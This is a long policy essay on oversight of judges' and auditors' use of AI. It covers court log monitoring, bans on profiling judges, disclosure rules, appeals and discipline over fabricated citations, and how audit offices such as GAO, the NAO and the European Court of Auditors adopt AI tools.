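Federal judges in the United States have already fought their own administrators over electronic monitoring. In December 2000, a committee worried about rising internet traffic asked the courts' Administrative Office to analyse it. According to the Judicial Conference of the United States (2001), the federal courts' policy-making body, the analysis suggested that personal use was a significant cause. The office then began writing confidentially to chief judges about possible misuse by court personnel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Defiant Judges Bar Monitoring of Staff Net Use*, the letters concerned computers used to visit music, pornography, share-trading or gambling sites, and the office suggested disciplining those responsible.

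In May 2001 the council of judges that runs the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had the monitoring software disconnected. Alex Kozinski, the leading opponent, had grown up in communist Romania and told the newspaper that "stuff like this makes my toes curl". According to The New Republic's *Chamber Music*, Chief Judge Mary Schroeder wrote that many judges expected the records to surface whenever the Senate considered a judge for promotion.

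The administrators also had a serious argument. The same software detected intruders, and the San Francisco connection also served the Eighth and Tenth Circuits, so the judges who switched it off removed a defence from other courts that had no say in the decision. The office's director, Leonidas Ralph Mecham, suggested that this might have compromised a court website during the trial of the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh, but technical staff at that court found that it had not.

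The two sides settled by separating the software's purposes. The Ninth Circuit turned intrusion detection back on, and the administrators stopped using the software anywhere in the country to identify large music and film files while a committee wrote new rules. *Judicial recommits monitoring proposal* describes the committee's proposed on-screen notice, under which anyone who used the system would consent to officials viewing and recording what they did. Edith Jones, an appeals judge in Houston, warned that the committee's recommendations could produce a workplace where "suspicion and paranoia may become rampant", according to a summary of her letter by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2003). The Judicial Conference sent the notice back for more work.

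The Conference instead approved less intrusive measures. It had the Administrative Office block four programs, including the file-sharing service Napster, so there was no need to find out who used them. It also left each court to enforce its own internet rules and told the office to audit whether the courts' enforcement methods were adequate. A court could treat AI the same way, by blocking unapproved chatbots on its network and auditing how each chambers checks its citations.

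The judges were arguing about which websites people visited. An AI log contains the questions people asked, so the case for separating security from supervision is stronger now.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Even public information can threaten judges. In 2019, France made court decisions available as free electronic data but restricted the use of judges' names. Article 33 of that year's justice reform makes it a criminal offence to reuse the identity of judges or court registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, whether that is the purpose of the reuse or only its effect. The wording comes from an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale.

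France's ban was meant to limit forum-shopping, in which litigants steer a case towards a favourable judge, according to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a developer writing as pommedeterresautee, who gave evidence to the official inquiry that preceded the law, recalls wider fears that each judge would be scored and face personal campaigns. For predictive tools, the inquiry had recommended the milder measures of transparency, light public control and certification, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

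The objection to the ban is that it also protects bad judging. Comparing judges can reveal that some treat similar defendants differently, as research on Virginia's risk scores did for race. Forbidding such comparisons makes these patterns harder to prove. A criminal penalty will also deter cautious researchers whose work might have been lawful.

A court can apply the French idea to AI audits without using criminal law. It can let auditors collect what they need to find faults and forbid anyone to reuse that information to rank judges. "Purpose or effect" is a good test for such reuse, because a table meant to plan training has the effect of a ranking if it lists judges by their number of errors.

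### Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

Some Chinese courts, by contrast, use systems that compare a judge's ruling with those in similar cases and flag it if it differs too much. In guidance of December 2022, the Supreme People's Court listed such warnings among the uses of AI in managing courts. The same guidance forbids AI to decide cases and lets judges decline its help.

Consistent sentencing is a legitimate reason for the alerts, since a judge may not know what sentences colleagues have been giving. If only the judge sees the alert, it is much like a note from a well-informed clerk.

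An alert affects a judge differently if a superior can see it. Suppose a system flags the 5 per cent of sentences furthest from the average, however sound they are. A judge who passes 300 sentences a year can expect about 15 alerts. Judges who want fewer alerts will move towards the average. The range of sentences then narrows, so the next year the system flags smaller departures from the average.

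The system also has to match similar cases. If it matches thefts by the value of the goods but not by circumstances, such as a defendant stealing food for a child, it will flag the judge who took the child into account. Satterthwaite's warning that Chinese judges have an incentive to conform to the model applies especially here, because the alert identifies the judge before anyone has shown that the ruling is wrong.

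### Whether to tell the parties

The judge may be the only person who knows that a decision was prepared with AI, so the losing party may have no reason to suspect an omission. Official texts differ widely on whether the judge should disclose the use of AI.

| Text | Duty to disclose | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, guidance | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Not specified |
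| California, Rule 10.430 | Yes, if a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, but not for judges' adjudicative tasks | How AI was used, and which system |
| California, Standard 10.80 | Judges should consider it when AI helps create content for the public | The judge decides |
| US federal courts, interim guidance | Users should consider whether to disclose, and to whom | The user decides |
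| Colombia, 2024 rules | Yes, especially when AI affects a substantive decision | Tool, model, supplier, date, purpose, prompts and the location of AI text |

The strictest wording in the Judicial Council of California's rule covers only work that consists "entirely" of AI output, so anyone can avoid it by adding a sentence. Under the federal guidance, as the Administrative Office of the United States Courts describes it, users are asked to weigh disclosure against confidentiality and other obligations. A judge could follow that guidance and disclose everything or nothing.

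Colombia's rules grew out of a case about a boy with autism. His mother had asked the courts to make his health insurer waive its charges for his therapy and pay for transport. The appeal judge ruled for her in January 2023. The judgment quoted four questions the judge had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. The questions were whether an autistic child was exempt from the charges, whether courts should grant such claims, whether the charges were a barrier to treatment, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases.

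Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. It held that his decision was valid because he had identified the law, applied a precedent and reached a conclusion before consulting ChatGPT. But it found that he had not been transparent enough. When the court tested ChatGPT, the answers varied according to whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student, so quoting the questions without their context gave only a partial picture. One answer also attributed the exemption to the wrong statute. The court added that judges should not ask a general chatbot how to resolve a case, as at least one of the judge's four questions did.

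The finding that the judge decided first is open to doubt, because the court relied on the order of the reasoning in the judgment and on the judge's own testimony. People often write down their reasons in a different order from how they thought of them. A timestamped log might have settled the point, but it would have exposed the deliberations. Taking the judge's testimony was already in tension with the UN principle that protects judges from having to give such testimony.

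Under the ruling, a judge must tell the parties about any use of AI. The judge must also explain why it was necessary, how the system works, what its limits are, where its output appears in the decision and how the judge learned to use it. *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024), issued in response by the judicial council (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura), also requires the judge to disclose the prompts, which may go in a footnote or an annex.

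Publishing prompts makes it much easier to challenge a leading question, but it also reveals to the public the material that deliberative secrecy protects. The same rules allow judges to simulate different outcomes of a case, subject to special transparency requirements. A judge who tests the argument for each side would apparently have to publish both attempts, and on appeal the losing party would quote the one more sympathetic to it. Some judges will stop testing arguments, and others will do it secretly on a private phone, which nobody could detect without a log that the rules do not require.

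In August 2025, the British tax judge Christopher McNall reported using AI in a decision on whether the tax authority had to disclose documents to people appealing over about £15 million in tax. In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), he stated that he had used it mainly to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries and had not used it for legal research. He named the tool, a private version of Microsoft Copilot for judges, and explained that the case suited AI because there was no hearing and nobody's honesty was in dispute. According to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, this appeared to be the first published UK decision of its kind.

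McNall did not publish the prompts or the summaries. The parties could still check the result, because he listed the five submissions he had considered, all of which they had written. A party whose argument was missing could notice and seek permission to appeal. In the same decision, he refused to order the tax authority to release its internal papers, saying that the appeals were not "a roving inquiry" into its "internal musings". A judge's prompts deserve at least as much protection as those papers.

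The main argument against any disclosure is that judges don't announce when a clerk has summarised the evidence, so they shouldn't have to announce when an AI tool has. Disclosure might also encourage the loser to challenge how the judge worked instead of what the judge decided, and it would become meaningless if every search in a legal database required it. But the comparison with clerks is weaker than it seems. A judge chooses a clerk, can question them and learns their weaknesses, while the same fault in an AI tool can affect hundreds of cases. A party who knows which tool the court used can check whether it has a known fault.

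Research on public trust doesn't settle whether to disclose AI use. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people accepted algorithmic advice more readily once a human had reviewed it. They knew that an algorithm was involved, so disclosure need not destroy confidence. But the experiment did not compare a judge who disclosed AI use with one who didn't. A court could commission that test by giving people the same judgment with no statement, a short statement or the full prompts, and telling half of them that they had lost the case. The test should also measure whether readers who know about the AI are more likely to find an omission planted in the judgment, since helping people correct mistakes matters more than trust.

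Until such evidence exists, the better rule is to require a short statement when AI has summarised evidence or arguments, or drafted reasons. The statement should name the tool and the task and say what the judge checked. For routine searches and spelling corrections, the court can publish a general list of its tools and their test results.

### A workable arrangement

The judiciary should hold the logs on servers it controls, under a contract that prevents the supplier from reading or keeping them. McNall's decision describes the data judges enter into their version of Copilot as secure and private. That keeps the data from the public, but judges also need to know which administrators can open a conversation, since the 2001 dispute was entirely about people inside the judiciary.

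A written rule should let people use the logs only to keep the system secure, repair a fault in a tool, correct a known error or produce statistics. It should forbid using them for appraisal, promotion or assigning cases. Any use in disciplinary proceedings would need its own safeguards. Administrators can do most security work using only the times and volumes of use. If they must open a judge's conversation with a tool, the system should record who opened it and why, and notify the judge unless that would help an intruder.

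The regular audit should use a random sample of published decisions, and the auditors should receive copies without the judges' names. They could recover the names in minutes from the public versions, so the main safeguard has to be the rule against ranking judges. The court should report each error only to the judge concerned and publish the total number of errors with its uncertainty interval.

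The court can also test the tool's performance in live use without letting anyone read the questions. A program on the court's own servers could extract the citations from the tool's answers, look them up and report only how many do not exist. This would catch invented cases that judges removed before signing, which the audit of published decisions cannot catch. It would not catch omissions, so judges who notice a bad summary could volunteer the conversation after removing whatever reveals their reasoning. The supplier could use these examples to fix the tool, although they can't produce an error rate.

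Keeping the logs inside the courts does not protect them if the government controls the chief justice. It would help to encrypt them so that opening one requires both an administrator and a judge elected by colleagues. An outside body could also inspect the record of who opened which logs, without ever seeing the conversations. In a country where even these people are likely to come under pressure, the court should keep usage counts but store no conversations. This would make faults harder to trace, but judges could still ask a tool for the best argument against the government without the conversation being stored.

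## Appeal, discipline and questions from legislators

An error in a published decision can lead to an appeal against the decision, a complaint about the judge's conduct or a letter from a legislator. A legislator can ask about the decision or the judge, but cannot change a ruling or suspend anybody. In the US federal courts, these three processes work as follows.

| Response | Who starts it | What it examines | What it can lead to | What it misses |
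|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A party to the case | The decision and the case record | A cancelled or changed decision, sometimes a new judge | Errors that no party notices or can afford to challenge |
| Conduct complaint | Anyone, or the chief judge of the circuit | The judge's behaviour | A reprimand, a temporary stop to new cases, a request to retire | Whether the ruling was right |
| Legislator's letter | A legislator, often a committee chair | Whatever the letter asks about | Answers, if the judge chooses to give them | Errors that attract no publicity |

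### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (No. 25-60496), three Fifth Circuit judges cancelled an injunction by Judge Wingate and reassigned the case to another judge. The injunction had blocked parts of Mississippi's law on diversity programmes pending trial. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it.

The fabrications the opinion lists were in the July 2025 restraining order and its replacement, but the order on appeal was the injunction Wingate granted later that summer. The majority also held that he had misread Supreme Court precedent, according to Robinson. An appeals court can cancel an injunction for that reason alone, so the ruling does not settle whether the fabrications would have been enough on their own. The panel left the next judge to decide whether the law is constitutional, but spent ten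 pages explaining how to read it and which law to apply.

The ruling hurt the teachers, students and parents who had sued, although they had not written the faulty orders. Bates (2026) reports in *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* that the parts of the law Wingate had blocked can now take effect. The plaintiffs can still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

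Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the opinion's final paragraph, which cancels the injunction, returns the case to the lower court and orders the change of judge. She therefore agreed with all of the panel's orders without endorsing its criticism of Wingate or its ten pages of instructions. In her own three-sentence opinion, she stressed that teachers must remain free to teach students not to discriminate, according to Arrington. This may mean that she had doubts about how the majority read the law.

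The majority called the proceedings "a botch job" and the errors "extraordinarily grave", a phrase that also appears in Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'*. The majority also said that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda. But if an AI tool produced the errors, they are evidence of carelessness, and the majority would need other evidence of an agenda.

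A trial judge can hardly answer such an accusation, because the judge is not a party to the appeal and gets no hearing. Some Fifth Circuit judges dislike this use of appeals. Bloomberg Government's *Fifth Circuit Liberals Chide Judges’ Critiques of Trial Court* reports that Judge Higginson, in an opinion other judges joined, objected to colleagues who speak of "policing" trial judges.

The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate, whereas lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to the bar, as Robinson points out. The difference arises because US law lets a panel hearing an appeal correct a judge's orders but gives the power to reprimand the judge to the circuit's judicial council.

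### When a case moves to another judge

Appeals judges rarely take a case away from a trial judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for doing so, set out in earlier decisions such as *Miller v. Sam Houston State University* (2021). The panel found that this case met both. Under the stricter test, the court considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty putting aside views that the appeals court has rejected, whether reassigning the case would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the wasted effort would outweigh the benefit. The more lenient test is met if an objective observer might reasonably question the judge's impartiality.

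Little work would be wasted here. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that both sides were still collecting evidence in the lower court when the panel heard the appeal on 31 August. The trial would have no jury, so Wingate would have decided the facts as well as the law, which made the appearance of justice more important than usual.

It is harder to show that Wingate could not put his earlier views aside. A judge who carelessly let one bad draft through may apply the law correctly the next time. The better evidence against him is that, after the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, he replaced the order without explaining why and refused to restore the original to the docket. The state could reasonably doubt that he would be open about another mistake.

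Replacing a judge is not formally a punishment, but it is the closest thing to one that an appeals panel can order. Appeals judges who disliked a colleague's rulings could also use one false citation as a pretext to remove that colleague from an important case. The Fifth Circuit panel at least gave notice when its clerk told the lawyers on 21 August to prepare to argue whether the case should move. The panel then left the choice of the new judge to the district's chief judge. A random draw would be safer, because a chief judge who picks the replacement can influence the result.

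### Whether the order should stand

At the August hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, agreed that the errors were serious but argued that the decision to grant the restraining order had not come from AI. That is probably true, since Wingate granted the injunction after learning of most of the errors. But one of the judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed him, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Nobody could be sure of that without examining his deliberations.

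Other courts have disagreed. The Georgia appeals court in *Shahid* treated fake citations as requiring reversal, while the California judges in the dispute over the dog left the order in force. Automatic reversal is simple and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. It also penalises the winning side, which may be a parent who relies on a protective order, for the judge's mistake. A lawyer who spots a false citation would have a reason to keep quiet until the appeal. If a decision instead stands whenever real law supports the result, judges face almost no consequences for false citations.

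Whether appeals judges send back a ruling that cites an invented case should depend on what the original judge had to decide. If the dispute is only about what a statute means, appeals judges decide the point afresh anyway. They can strike out the invented case and uphold the result with real ones, and sending the ruling back would only cause delay.

If the judge had to find facts or use discretion, nobody can know what would have happened without the false material, so the case should normally go back for a new decision. Most injunctions fall into this category. An applicant must show, among other things, that they are likely to suffer harm that a court could not repair later. A judge who believed the July order's unsupported claim about cancelled programmes would have found it easier to conclude that such harm was likely.

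US federal appeals courts generally disregard errors that did not affect the parties' substantial rights, and the party attacking the decision usually has to show that an error affected them. When a decision contains fabricated material, it would be fairer to make the party defending it show that the remaining reasons are enough to support it. The court could settle this from the published decision and the case record, without seeing the judge's drafts or prompts. If cancelling an order might put somebody in danger, the court could leave it in force for a few weeks while a judge reconsiders it.

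Appeals are slow even under a good rule. The Fifth Circuit ruled 15 months after the restraining order. Lawyers in another lawsuit cited Judge Neals's faulty CorMedix opinion long before any appeals court could have corrected it.

### Why conduct bodies leave rulings alone

Anyone can complain about a US federal judge under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. The complaint goes to the chief judge of the circuit, who can also initiate one. A statement from the Judicial Council of the Fifth Circuit (2026) describes how the procedure was used in a case unrelated to AI. The chief judge issued a complaint against Ada Brown, a Texas judge, on 1 October, and on 16 October appointed a special committee to investigate it. The same day, the committee ordered Brown to attend an interview two weeks later. After such an investigation, the council can reprimand a judge, temporarily stop assigning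 the judge new cases or ask the judge to retire. Only Congress can remove a judge, by impeachment.

Under section 352 of title 28 of the US Code, the chief judge may dismiss a complaint against a judge that is "directly related to the merits of a decision or procedural ruling". Without this exclusion, every losing party could take the ruling to people with power over the trial judge's career, and judges would have a reason to avoid decisions that powerful litigants dislike.

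The government is the most powerful litigant, and it files complaints against judges. *DOJ files ethics complaint against 7 federal judges* (Viviani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Department of Justice accused seven federal judges in Minnesota of breaching judicial ethics by speaking publicly about pressure on their courthouse during a surge in immigration enforcement. If the law also allowed complaints about the merits of a ruling, the department could file one whenever it lost a case.

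Complaints are normally confidential while the judges investigate, so outsiders cannot tell how many concern AI. The council released documents about Brown only after press reports had revealed the complaints and Brown had sent confidential material to journalists.

### Legal error or lack of diligence

A judge who signs an order citing an invented case has made a legal error, failed to do the work properly, or both. If it is only a legal error, section 352 rules out a conduct complaint.

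The argument for treating faulty citations as legal error rather than misconduct is that citations are part of a judge's reasons, which appeals exist to review. Judges misquoted cases long before AI without facing discipline for each mistake. Discipline would also be difficult to limit to invented cases. The CorMedix opinion plainly erred by reporting case outcomes backwards, but lawyers argue every day about subtler misreadings. A conduct body that punished the plain mistakes would soon receive complaints about the rest. It might also demand drafts and notes protected by deliberative secrecy to find out whether a judge had been careless.

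The argument for diligence is that a case can be shown not to exist without interpreting anything. A complaint about *Cousins*, the nonexistent case in Wingate's corrected order, need not touch the merits, because it could succeed even if the order was right in every other respect. According to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, the federal courts' interim guidance includes a reminder that judges are accountable for all work done with AI. That reminder means little if an appeal is the only possible consequence, because an appeal burdens the parties far more than the judge.

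The diligence argument is convincing when a ruling contains invented cases, quotations or parties, but errors in describing real cases are better left to appeals. Failing to catch a single invented citation, though, should not lead to discipline. Under the federal rules on delay, which are a useful model, a late decision in one case is generally not misconduct, but habitual delay in many unrelated cases can be. Similarly, the California Supreme Court held in *Oberholzer v. Commission on Judicial Performance* (1999) that legal error is misconduct only when it is accompanied by something more, such as bad faith, bias or intentional disregard of the law.

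A judge's reaction to an error can be more serious than the error. A conduct body could examine why Wingate backdated his replacement order without judging his reasoning on the diversity law. But he issued a ruling refusing the state's request to restore the original order, and section 352 protects procedural rulings as well as final decisions. Investigators would have to separate his concealment from the ruling in which he declined to explain it, and he could plausibly object that they were punishing him for the ruling.

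Proceedings in other countries have started from different kinds of fault. In the Spanish case, the alleged offence was how the judge had prepared the ruling, and the officials disagreed about whether that was an offence. Brazil's council acted because a published decision contained invented precedents. Brazil's approach is safer for judicial independence, because anyone could confirm the fault without asking how the judge worked.

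An Oklahoma judge in the United States has also admitted to issuing AI fabrications, as the Queens Daily Eagle (2026) reports in *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable*. Vance and Bose observe that judges face little accountability for such errors, even though lawyers are increasingly punished for them.

### New York's bill

Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill (S.10741) in New York on 16 November 2026 that largely adopts the diligence view. It would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority when deciding a case, according to the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Despite that headline, using AI would not in itself be misconduct under the bill.

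The New York bill's definition of fabricated authority covers sources that do not exist and serious misdescriptions of sources that do, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026). The fabrication must also be material, meaning that it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights. The bill excludes good-faith interpretation, immaterial typing or clerical errors, and other immaterial errors that a judge can quickly correct without harming anyone.

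Hinchey wants judges to rely on "real case law and facts", but this definition appears to leave out invented facts. A nonexistent plaintiff is not a legal authority, and neither is a declaration by someone who may not exist. In the Mississippi order, the bill would probably cover only the false quotations from the statute and *Cousins*. In the CorMedix opinion, it would not cover the invented statement attributed to the company's chief executive, which may have been the most damaging error.

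New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate. It would have to consider how many fabrications there were, how material they were, whether they affected the result, what training and checking procedures the judge had, and whether the judge repeated the error or corrected it promptly. Its existing powers range from admonishing a judge to removing one, and it could also refer a finding of misconduct to the state Assembly, which can impeach. The governor and legislative leaders choose eight of the commission's eleven members, so it is not fully independent of politics, although a judge can ask the state's highest court to review a sanction.

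Suppose a law clerk secretly uses a chatbot, puts an invented case in a draft, and the judge signs it after a quick read. The judge did not know, so the commission would have to find recklessness. New York's criminal law defines a reckless person as someone who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it. If the commission used that meaning, it would find recklessness if the judge knew that the clerks used chatbots and had no citation check, but not if the judge had banned chatbots and required a check that the clerk skipped.

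A judge who had never asked the clerks about AI would be harder to classify, and might have a better defence than one who had asked and then written imperfect rules. The commission's duty to consider training should make ignorance less of an advantage. New York already requires judges to take an AI course before using the tools. A judge who has taken it can hardly claim not to know that chatbots invent cases, though one who avoids both AI and the course still could.

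The word "adopts" covers orders that a party's lawyer has drafted. The Georgia judge in the Payne case signed an order with false citations from a prosecutor's draft, and the other side had given no warning. In New York, the commission would probably find this careless but not reckless, though that defence will weaken as such incidents become better known. The Fresno judge copied a brief after the opposing lawyer had objected in writing that one of its cases did not exist. A New York judge who read such an objection and ignored it would have acted knowingly or come very close. A judge who never read it would have to argue that not reading a party's filing was merely careless.

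The commission could decide most of these cases from warnings in the case file, written chambers procedures, training records and the time between a complaint and a correction, without seeing a judge's drafts or AI logs. The judge could volunteer a draft or log to show that somebody had checked the citations, but the commission should not treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

The weakest part of the bill is the instruction to consider whether a fabrication affected the result. An appeals court faces the same question, so the court and the commission could give different answers about the same order. The commission would also be speculating about what the judge would otherwise have decided, which comes close to reviewing the merits. It would do better to wait for any appeal to end and accept the appeals court's finding. If nobody appeals, the commission can apply the materiality test, because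 it can judge from the decision itself whether a false citation was capable of affecting the analysis.

Hinchey argues that New York should act before it has failures like those in the federal courts. Doing so would probably lead to more complaints. A losing party could run every unfavourable ruling through an AI citation checker, and Liu and colleagues found that such checkers can raise many false alarms. The commission could screen these complaints by having a librarian look up the disputed citation before it notifies the judge.

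The bill is in the Senate's Rules Committee. The commission is reviewing it and has not commented. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in 2027, but she will have to reintroduce it because it lapses with the current legislature at the end of December. That would be a convenient time to extend it to cover invented parties and evidence.

### The Senate's letters

Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate and Neals on 6 October 2025. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI to prepare the decisions, and whether anyone had entered non-public case information into it. He also asked them to put the original orders back on the docket, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

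Both judges answered Grassley's letters quickly. By 21 October, the Administrative Office had forwarded their replies, in which they admitted that AI was involved and described new checks in their chambers. Wingate had refused to give the parties an explanation in August, but he gave one to the senator, and the Fifth Circuit relied on it a year later. Grassley could not compel everything he wanted by letter, however, and Wingate still defended keeping the first order off the docket.

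Legislators have good reasons to question judges about their use of AI. They fund the courts, write the laws on judicial conduct and are responsible for impeachment. Conduct complaints are confidential, and an appeal reveals little about how a ruling was drafted. Because legislators are outside the judiciary, they may also ask about things its leaders would prefer not to know. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley praised two judges for their honesty and called for permanent AI policies throughout the federal courts.

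The danger is that legislators will choose which judges to question by how they ruled. Suppose ten judges sign orders with false citations, six of them in rulings against the government and four in its favour. If a committee writes only to the six, each letter contains a fair question and looks proper on its own, but every judge can see from the pattern that ruling against the government brings unwelcome attention. AI makes such letters easier to justify, because so many federal judges have used it that a senator can ask almost any of them about it.

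Grassley does not appear to have singled out the judges for partisan reasons. News reports had already exposed both decisions. Wingate's blocked a conservative state law, but President Reagan, a Republican like Grassley, had appointed him. The other concerned a dispute between investors and a drug company. The timing was less fortunate, because Grassley criticised Wingate's order while Wingate was still handling the Mississippi case and expected to hold the trial. Grassley also chairs the committee that considers nominations to the federal bench. In its reply, the Administrative Office first thanked him for his prompt consideration of nominees in North Carolina, which is ordinary courtesy but shows how much the courts depend on the committee.

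A committee could reduce the risk by publishing its criterion for sending letters before it sends any. For example, it could write whenever a court has withdrawn or corrected a decision because of invented material, whichever side won. The senior member of the opposing party could co-sign each letter. The committee should ask only how the false material got in, whether the public record is complete and what has changed since. It should not ask why the judge ruled as they did or what they asked a chatbot. While the case is pending, the judge should put the answer on the docket so that the parties can see it too.

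Questions to the Administrative Office carry less risk because they need not mention any judge. The office's letter to Grassley mentioned a possible website where courts could share their AI rules, but did not include the number of decisions that judges had withdrawn or corrected because of fabricated material. Congress could ask for that number every year, along with the kind of error and how long it took to correct, but without the judges' names or which side won.

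## Auditors general and ombudsmen

Auditors general and ombudsmen are independent office-holders, like judges, but they report to legislatures as a normal part of their work, whereas a legislator who asks a judge to explain a ruling risks interfering with it. Some audit offices also let outsiders read their working files. Courts can therefore learn from auditors general and ombudsmen how much inspection an office can accept without losing control of its conclusions.

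### Who may not interfere

Auditors general take their standards of independence from two texts by INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices. *The Lima Declaration* (1977) requires an audit office to be independent of the bodies it audits and protected from outside influence. It calls for a constitutional guarantee of both, enforced by a supreme court. It also acknowledges that no state institution can be absolutely independent, because each is part of the state.

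Under the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), neither the government nor the legislature may direct what a supreme audit institution (SAI) examines, how it does the work, what it reports or how it manages itself. The legislature may ask for a particular audit but may not dictate the result. A government that ordered its auditors to use a particular AI tool would therefore breach the declaration, even if the tool were good. The declaration states that no audit office meets all its detailed provisions.

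The main European text on ombudsmen is the *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. Under these principles, an ombudsman may not take instructions from any authority. Parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman for a single term of at least seven years, and only incapacity or misconduct justifies removal. Ombudsmen and their decision-making staff are immune from legal process for what they say and do officially, even after they leave.

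The Venice Principles also limit an ombudsman's investigations of courts to procedural efficiency and administration. An ombudsman could look into scheduling software that loses applications, but not into a judge's reliance on a bad AI summary.

None of these texts makes an office's staff independent of its head. The Lima Declaration defines the members it protects as those who make the institution's decisions and answer for them. Other audit staff need protection from the bodies they audit, not from their own auditor general. An auditor general can therefore tell staff which AI tool to use and read every question they type into it without infringing anyone's independence, whereas a chief justice who did the same to judges would infringe their decisional independence.

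### Errors without an appeal court

A party can appeal against a court's judgment, but an audited body usually has no higher auditor to appeal to. Some audit institutions issue enforceable judgments. Others issue advisory findings, and under INTOSAI's Lima Declaration the government remains fully responsible for what it does with them. Ombudsmen also make recommendations. The Venice Principles entitle them to a reply within a reasonable time but do not require the recipient to follow the recommendations.

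Wrong advice from these offices can still do harm, because governments often follow their advice. In the six years to March 2025, the UK government accepted, at least in part, 96 per cent of the recommendations in the National Audit Office's value-for-money reports, which examine whether public bodies have spent money well (National Audit Office, *Transparency Report 2025-26*, 2026).

The nearest equivalent to an appeal is the audited body's right to comment. Auditors have to give its views due consideration, and it knows its own accounts better than they do. It will challenge a false accusation, but it has no reason to point out what the auditors missed. If an AI tool reads 4,000 invoices but skips a scanned annex that contains a fraudulent payment, the omission is unlikely to be reported, because the only people who have seen the annex want the payment to stay hidden.

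Complaints to an ombudsman have a similar weakness. A complainant whose case the ombudsman rejects has a strong motive to look for mistakes, but may never have seen the public body's documents. The public body has seen them, but has little reason to look for mistakes in a decision that favours it.

### How audit offices use AI

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, publishes a list of its AI uses. In March 2026 the list included ten, five of them in operation. One tool searches and sorts other auditors' findings on organisations that receive federal money. The other four group public comments by theme, copy information from PDF files into tables, search legislation for clauses that order GAO to carry out an audit, and summarise answers to GAO's staff survey. A generative AI assistant for staff was still a late-stage prototype.

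Most of these tasks involve finding and sorting, which makes some errors easy to check. An auditor can compare a copied figure with the PDF, but a missed clause that requires a report to Congress is harder to notice and may go undetected until someone there asks for the report.

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, sets firmer conditions for audit work. A person must review AI-generated content before it informs an audit, and the content must be disclosed and based on verifiable sources. AI must not replace site visits or other first-hand evidence. GAO also plans to document the data, processing steps and suppliers behind any AI system that informs a published finding. But it rates its work in this area as "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and does not expect to have metrics for its AI strategy until the 2027 update.

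The NAO piloted Microsoft's Copilot in 2025–26, and its executives then approved it for the whole organisation. A steering group checks that proposed uses of AI in financial audits meet professional standards. The NAO reports that early experience "demonstrated opportunities" to improve productivity and quality, which is weaker than saying it measured an improvement. Under the AI strategy it published in August, the NAO (2026) plans to give staff Copilot in 2026–27 and start measuring cost, performance and benefits the year after. By then it will be harder to find auditors who don't use Copilot to compare with those who do.

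The European Court of Auditors examines the EU's finances and, despite its name, issues reports instead of judgments. According to its *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030*, half its staff had a general-purpose AI tool by November 2025, and it planned to give one to everybody by early 2026. Its auditors also tried using AI to complete audit checklists and found that rewording the questions would considerably improve the answers.

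That result is useful to anyone who tests such tools. A checklist might include the question, "Was the contract advertised and awarded to the best eligible bidder?" An auditor sees two questions and answers both, but an AI tool may find the advertisement, answer yes and never examine the award. A court could get the same kind of half-answer if it asked a tool whether a claim was "in time and properly served".

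The Australian National Audit Office has made two senior officials accountable for AI and introduced mandatory training, according to an ANAO statement (2025). It has also implemented an AI policy from the Digital Transformation Agency, which is part of the government it audits. An auditor can follow a sensible government policy and remain independent, but that would change if the agency could rewrite the policy to deny auditors a useful tool.

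### When the audited body supplies the tool

The European Court of Auditors plans to work with the European Commission on adapting the Commission's AI tools for the Court's use, and to explore connecting them to the Court's internal knowledge bases. The Commission is one of the main bodies the Court audits. Sharing tools saves money and avoids duplicated work, but whoever runs the system may be able to see the auditors' questions. A question about one contractor's invoices could reveal a finding to the Commission months before the auditors write it down.

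The strategy does include some protection. The auditors intend to set their own security requirements, keep a separate library of prompts, and consider running AI models on their own premises when confidentiality requires it. For work on the Commission, they should go further and use only systems whose logs the Commission cannot open. Courts face the same problem when a justice ministry runs their servers.

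A commercial product creates a smaller conflict of interest. An audit office that examines government software contracts may use a drafting assistant supplied by one of the contractors. The office could check the assistant for favouritism by swapping suppliers' names, as in the tests of court tools.

### Errors in audits and complaints

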